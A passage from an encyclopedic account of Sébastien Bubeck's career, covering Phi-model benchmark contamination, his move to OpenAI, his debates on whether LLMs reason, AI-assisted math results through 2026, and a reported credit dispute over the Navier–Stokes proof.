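| Phi-3-mini, short input | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3-mini, long input | 75.7 | 74.6 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3-medium, short input | 87.4 | 85.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3-medium, long input | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
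| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

Zhang and colleagues reported that the Phi and Mistral families were systematically overfit, meaning that their scores on the old benchmark overstated their ability. The individual Phi-3 figures are uncertain, because chance can easily move a gap by a point or two and the choice of prompt moves some of them further. The pattern across the Phi models is stronger evidence, since all six did worse on the new problems with the standard prompt and five did worse with the other prompt.

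But the drops are small compared with the models' scores. phi-2 solved half of the problems in the new benchmark, which it cannot have seen, while Llama 2 70B, with over 25 times as many parameters, solved 54%. On the old benchmark, phi-2 was slightly ahead. Microsoft's "25 times larger" comparison was therefore somewhat inflated for this kind of math, but still roughly right.

The study also does not show that Microsoft trained on the test questions. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8k word for word tended to show larger drops, but the relationship was modest and had clear exceptions. Zhang and colleagues suggested other causes, such as collecting training data similar to a benchmark or choosing the final version of a model by its benchmark scores. Developers who use synthetic exercises can easily create data similar to a benchmark, even by accident, but the study did not examine Phi's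 training data.

### How phi-4 answered the objection

In December 2024, *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024), which still listed Bubeck as an author, described a 14-billion-parameter model and addressed contamination. The researchers had improved their search for overlapping text but conceded that it could still miss rephrased questions. As a stronger check, they tested the model on an exam that did not exist when they collected the training data.

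This was the November 2024 round of the AMC 10 and 12, the contests that begin the selection for the US Math Olympiad team. The maximum score is 150, and guessing every answer would earn about 30. All three final candidates for phi-4 averaged above 89. The chosen one beat much larger models, excluding reasoning models, which the team put in a separate class because they cost far more to run. The team disclosed that it had seen two of the three scores before choosing, but the scores were so close that this hardly matters.

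The contest is strong evidence that phi-4's mathematical ability was real, but it covers only one subject and does not resolve doubts about the earlier models. The team also kept a private benchmark of original questions, on which phi-4 scored 56%, below GPT-4o mini at 59% and GPT-4o at 72%. On MATH, a public set of competition problems, phi-4 had beaten GPT-4o by 80% to 75%. Contamination could explain the reversal, but the private benchmark also tests skills such as debugging and finding errors in proofs, so phi-4 may instead have been a narrower model.

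GPT-4o was also phi-4's teacher, which raises the question of how phi-4 could outperform it. For many questions, Abdin and colleagues generated several answers and kept the most common one. They also tested generated code by running it, and had a model criticize and revise its own drafts. The resulting text was probably more reliable than a typical single answer from GPT-4o.

In the phi-4 experiments, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic text matched or beat the earlier phi-3-medium on nearly every test of reasoning and code, but fell 15 points behind it on trivia. Better data can make up for a good deal of size in reasoning, but much less in factual knowledge. phi-4's final training mixture was 40% synthetic text and 15% rewritten web pages, and the rest was code, ordinary web pages, books and papers. The team also found that questions written by people were substantially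 more useful than synthetic ones.

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that phi-4 trained for 21 days on 1,920 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is over a thousand times the chip-days that phi-1 needed, and the H100 is newer and faster than the chip used for phi-1.

### The departure

Bubeck's move was public before the phi-4 report appeared. On October 14, 2024, Microsoft announced that he had decided to leave "to further his work toward developing AGI", according to Silicon Republic's *Microsoft VP of AI research leaves to join OpenAI* (2024). The company said it looked forward to continuing the relationship through his work with OpenAI. His role there was not public, and he did not immediately respond to Reuters' request to confirm the move. The Computer History Museum lists him as a member of OpenAI's technical staff. He had been a vice president and distinguished scientist at Microsoft.

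The stated reason came from Microsoft, the employer he was leaving, and does not explain why he could not pursue AGI there. A plausible guess is that he wanted to work on the largest models after spending more than a year training small ones on the output of OpenAI's models.

Tech.co's *OpenAI Poaches Leading Microsoft AI Expert in Coup for ChatGPT* read more into the move, presenting the hire alongside OpenAI's reported restructuring plans and the recent departures of some of its key staff. The timing fits, but it does not show that OpenAI pursued Bubeck or needed him to fill a gap. Microsoft also described the decision as Bubeck's own, which fits poorly with the word "poaches".

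"Coup" is also a doubtful word, because Microsoft was both OpenAI's largest investor and its rival, as Bass (2024) noted in *Microsoft artificial intelligence VP Bubeck to join OpenAI*. Phi reflected both roles, since Microsoft used OpenAI's models to generate much of its training text and then measured the results against OpenAI's models. Bubeck led Microsoft's small-model work, so his departure hurt the company as a competitor, but as an investor it stood to gain from whatever he achieved at OpenAI.

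Reuters, citing the technology site The Information, reported that most of Bubeck's Phi co-authors were staying at Microsoft and planned to continue developing the models. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* followed in April 2025, and Microsoft still listed phi-2 in its model catalog in March 2026. Research on training models with synthetic textbooks has also continued. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), which cites the Phi reports, found that these textbooks work better as training data when their material is organized at the level of a whole book.

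## Debates on whether models reason, and Bubeck's forecasts of AGI

### Sparks versus embers

At a debate at the Simons Institute in Berkeley on December 5, 2024, less than two months after Microsoft announced his departure, Bubeck defended a much bolder claim than the one in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". He argued for the motion that current methods of scaling LLMs are enough to produce the new proof techniques needed to resolve major open conjectures. The motion's example, according to the Simons Institute's *Debate* (2024), was P ≠ NP, the conjecture that a computer can quickly check solutions to some problems that it cannot quickly solve.

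His opponent was Tom McCoy, a linguist at Yale. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had argued that training to predict the next word affects how LLMs perform, even on tasks where probability should not matter. Their running example was rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. A person who can decode one sentence can decode any other. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the sentences when the right answer was ordinary English, but only 13% when it was a jumble such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

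McCoy and colleagues explained this as a bias toward common wording. An LLM that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives some probability to several answers, and it tends to choose the one that is most likely as English. LLMs also do worse on rare tasks. A shift of 12 places is no harder than a shift of 13, but it is over 100 times rarer in Internet text. Given a sentence in the 12-place cipher, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

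This matters for the motion because a new proof technique is improbable text almost by definition. But McCoy and colleagues claimed only that such tasks are harder for LLMs, and expressly did not claim that LLMs can't do them. Proofs can also be checked, so a system that rarely produces a correct one may still succeed if it tries often enough and the failed attempts are rejected.

Two months before the debate, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On the cipher, o1 scored 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. Its worst result was close to GPT-4's best, but the gap between probable and improbable answers had not shrunk. On some rare tasks, o1 did as well as on the common versions. For example, it got 99.9% right when forming acronyms from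 the second letter of each word. But when the researchers made sorting harder by using words that all began with "i", o1 did better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

In the April 2026 OpenAI podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, Bubeck recalled a debate "a year and a half ago" that matches this one in date and subject. He said about 80% of the room voted against him at the start and about half did at the end. He called the doubters' view "just so wrong in hindsight" because models were beginning to do research-level mathematics eight months later.

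Later in the episode, though, he called the question of whether "scaling alone" would be enough "a wrong framing", since OpenAI also does a lot of other research. That remark weakens his own side of the motion. If the progress needed new ideas as well as scale, the skeptics were wrong about what LLMs would achieve but may have been right that the methods of 2024 were insufficient. Both sides can claim some support from what followed, because the motion's wording leaves unclear how much "current" methodology includes, and o1 already existed.

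### The debate with Emily Bender

On March 25, 2025, Bubeck debated Emily Bender at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View about whether LLMs understand anything or only mimic their training data. Bender and her co-authors introduced the term "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a language model that strings words together without grasping their meaning.

Bender's argument separates the form of language from its meaning. People who are talking rely on context and cues from the speaker as well as on words, while an LLM learns only from the words. As the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) summarizes her case, a chatbot's answer makes sense only because the reader makes sense of it. Bender called the claim that LLMs understand extraordinary, and said that it needs extraordinary evidence and that companies must not hide data that would help verify it. In her view, a good answer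 mainly shows how closely a system models its training text.

Bubeck replied that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder" and comes in degrees. He agreed that benchmarks don't show it, and said a person has to judge it by questioning the system and seeing how deep it can go, as his group did in 2023 when it removed the unicorn's horn. He described LLMs as both parrot and spark, with the balance shifting. This was more cautious than his 2023 statement that GPT-4 "really understands" what a unicorn is.

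He also suggested that people ask whether a chatbot has helped them understand something, instead of whether it understands. This avoids Bender's question, because a textbook can help readers understand a subject without understanding anything. Probing a system with follow-up questions is a better answer, at least to the charge of mimicry, because the questions can go beyond anything it might have memorized.

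Bender's position has a similar weak point. Her claim about modeling the training text is plausible for an exam question, whose answer may be in that text, but much less plausible for a proof that nobody had written before. However, a computer can check a formal proof by its form alone, so even a major theorem would not show that its author grasped meaning in Bender's sense. The mathematical results that followed are therefore much better evidence about the Simons motion than about this one.

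### A better bound and ten Erdős problems

In August 2025, Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, a paper on convex optimization, his old subject. The paper was about gradient descent, which looks for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly moving against the slope:

next point = current point − η × slope.

Here η is the step size. The paper examined whether the function's values along the way form a convex curve, which means that no step lowers the value by more than the step before it. The first version of the paper proved that the curve is convex for any η up to 1/L, where L is the fastest rate at which the slope can change. Bubeck asked GPT-5 Pro to improve this limit without adding assumptions, and it raised the limit to 1.5/L. He checked the proof and found it correct, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).

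The proof combines two standard inequalities for convex functions. If g₁ and g₂ are the slopes at two successive points, the inequalities show that the first step gains more than the second by at least

(1.5/L − η) × |g₁ − g₂|².

This cannot be negative as long as η is at most 1.5/L.

The paper's human authors had already done better in their second version, which reached 1.75/L, the highest limit possible. A larger step can fail, for example when L = 1, the step size is 1.9, and the function's slope rises steadily from −1 at the starting point to about 0.47 and then stays there. The function starts 0.50 above its minimum. The first step overshoots and ends 0.31 above the minimum, a gain of 0.19. The second step lands exactly on the minimum, a larger gain of 0.31.

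So GPT-5 Pro's result was two thirds of the way from the first human result to the second. It probably didn't copy the second version, because a copy would have given 1.75/L, and Bubeck said its proof was closer to the first. The result was real but minor mathematics, and experts had already proved a stronger one.

Ernest Ryu, then a mathematics professor at UCLA, provided a stronger case. Ryu, who later joined OpenAI, used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about whether Nesterov's accelerated gradient method always converges. He had failed to solve the problem in more than 40 hours of work without AI. With ChatGPT, he solved it in 12 hours over three days, correcting its mistakes and steering it toward approaches that looked new.

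Bubeck's best-known claim from this period went wrong. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that tracks which ones are open. Bloom lists a problem as open when he does not know of a solution, though one may already exist. GPT-5 found a solution to one of these problems in a paper from an unrelated field, which did not mention Erdős and used different mathematical language. Mark Sellke, Bubeck's co-author on the law of robustness, then tried the model on all the open problems, and it returned answers to ten.

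In October 2025, Bubeck announced the ten solutions on social media. Many readers took him to mean that the model had produced ten new proofs, but it had found the answers in existing papers. The post led to a public quarrel with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* calls the post misleading, whereas Bubeck said in the April podcast that people had misunderstood it. The Decoder's description seems fairer. Finding an answer in distant literature is useful and takes some mathematical skill, but "solved an open problem" normally means something else, and Bubeck knew how mathematicians use the phrase.

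By April 2026, he said, OpenAI's models had produced more than ten entirely new solutions to Erdős problems, good enough for top combinatorics journals. The models had then done what many people took his post to claim about six months earlier. This supports his broader point about speed, but the original announcement was still unclear.

### AGI time

Bubeck's preferred measure of this progress is "AGI time", the length of human thinking that an AI can imitate. On OpenAI's podcast, he said that models had gone from seconds to minutes, hours and days over four years. He said that two years earlier they could imitate a high school student thinking for a few minutes, and now a researcher thinking for days to a week.

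He then said that he did not like making forecasts, but predicted that within a year systems would think for weeks, and within two years they would think for years. He said that in one to two years, models could do "more or less everything that human researchers do". He added that they were already finding errors in published papers and asking questions that people wanted to write papers about.

AGI time is easy to grasp but hard to test, because Bubeck did not say which tasks count, how often a model has to succeed, or whether the time refers to how long the model works or how long a person would take. The evaluator METR defines its "time horizon" more strictly. It takes a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software, measures how long skilled people take to complete them, and reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving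 rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, METR put the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour.

METR also found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which multiplies it by about ten each year. If Bubeck's starting point of one week is right, that rate gives ten weeks after one year and about two years after the second, so his forecast roughly matches the measured trend. His starting point is more doubtful, because the 27 hours METR reported seven months after he spoke is still less than a working week. But he was talking mainly about mathematics and had access to unreleased models, so the two figures may not conflict.

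The larger uncertainty is whether the trend will last. Bubeck called the step to weeks and months "open research" and said he didn't think anyone knew exactly how to do it. One obstacle, according to Ryu, was that a single ChatGPT session could hold roughly 50 pages of a mathematics paper. Longer work would need a system that summarizes its own notes and returns to them, as OpenAI's coding agent Codex does with large programs. Doing "everything" that researchers do would also take more than long thinking, because, as Bubeck noted, hard problems in biology require laboratory experiments.

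Although he forecast that models will do scientists' work, Bubeck still wanted "more scientists than ever", because he thinks the purpose of science is to understand the world and gain control over it, and that solving problems is only a means. He saw a chance of a very bright future as long as people stay in control and choose which problems matter, because an AI has no stake in curing human diseases. He singled out the danger that people would "hand the keys to the castle" to AI, stop doing the hard work of checking results, and end up with a shallower understanding. He said expertise was more valuable than ever, and pointed to non-mathematicians who had posted long AI-written proofs that turned out to be wrong.

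These concerns are about how people use AI. In September 2026, OpenAI itself raised a concern about the speed of development, writing in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that steerable and accountable systems may require "more deliberate choices about the pace of progress".

### The Navier–Stokes proof

That announcement, on September 8, 2026, went far beyond the Erdős problems. An internal OpenAI system had proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Whether this can happen is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up, while its total energy stays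 finite.

OpenAI started the work on September 1, after hearing rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Nearly 100 AI agents first settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. The team then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used Codex to share the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

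The proof comes close to what Bubeck had defended at the Simons Institute, but the motion there was about new proof techniques, and people had supplied much of the technique for this proof. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already built breakdowns from an infinite sequence of well-behaved layers. Their method left the outside force too rough for the prize problem, and the AI system found a way to make it smooth. Quanta Magazine reported that the system relied heavily on their work. Specialists would have to judge whether the last step counts as a new technique, though the step was plainly hard.

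Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been following the same strategy with help from both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they published a breakdown result for the Euler equations with a smooth force. In a public statement, Buckmaster said OpenAI had begun its work after hearing about their progress, and he questioned whether it had arrived at the same approach independently. The pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster said that he did not know whether OpenAI had used that data and that he was not accusing anyone. At a press briefing, Bubeck denied using their work. "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," he said, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI said nobody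 had accessed the pair's specific data. It could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this "unlikely".

Buckmaster and Bubeck also disagree about what was said in private calls and messages. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author, and that when Buckmaster spoke of going public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck says he never asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster might lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he thought it inappropriate for Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, to be an author of the rewrite. He says he made the career remark in response to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press, withdrew it at once, and deeply apologizes for "this extremely poor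 choice of words". TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* notes that no independent process has examined the calls.

Bubeck told Alpöge that the model produced the proof "with very little human input", which Buckmaster says was untrue. According to OpenAI's own account, its team chose the problems, moved agents between them and passed results from group to group, so it did a considerable amount to direct the search. But Bubeck said that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not contribute much to the mathematics itself. If so, the episode weakens his April claim that getting new results out of these systems requires deep expertise.

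### Which conjectures have fallen

According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), OpenAI's models resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and in October the company released 706 significant results at once. On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. In 2023, Bubeck had imagined a GPT-5 proving it.

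Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reported that two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. In his debate with Bender, Bubeck had predicted that mathematicians would not accept breakthroughs by LLMs until people could fully grasp them. Mathematicians accepted this proof as correct within a day, although they have not yet worked out what they can learn from it.

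P versus NP, the example in the Simons motion, was still open in September 2026, according to ChatSlide's *OpenAI Cracked Navier-Stokes. Next Target* (2026). The Riemann proof does not settle it, and neither does a related result from October, when OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. That hypothesis held that any method for solving a standard logic problem takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. P ≠ NP is the weaker claim that no method solves the problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Since a method can take less than exponential time but more than polynomial time, P ≠ NP may still be true.
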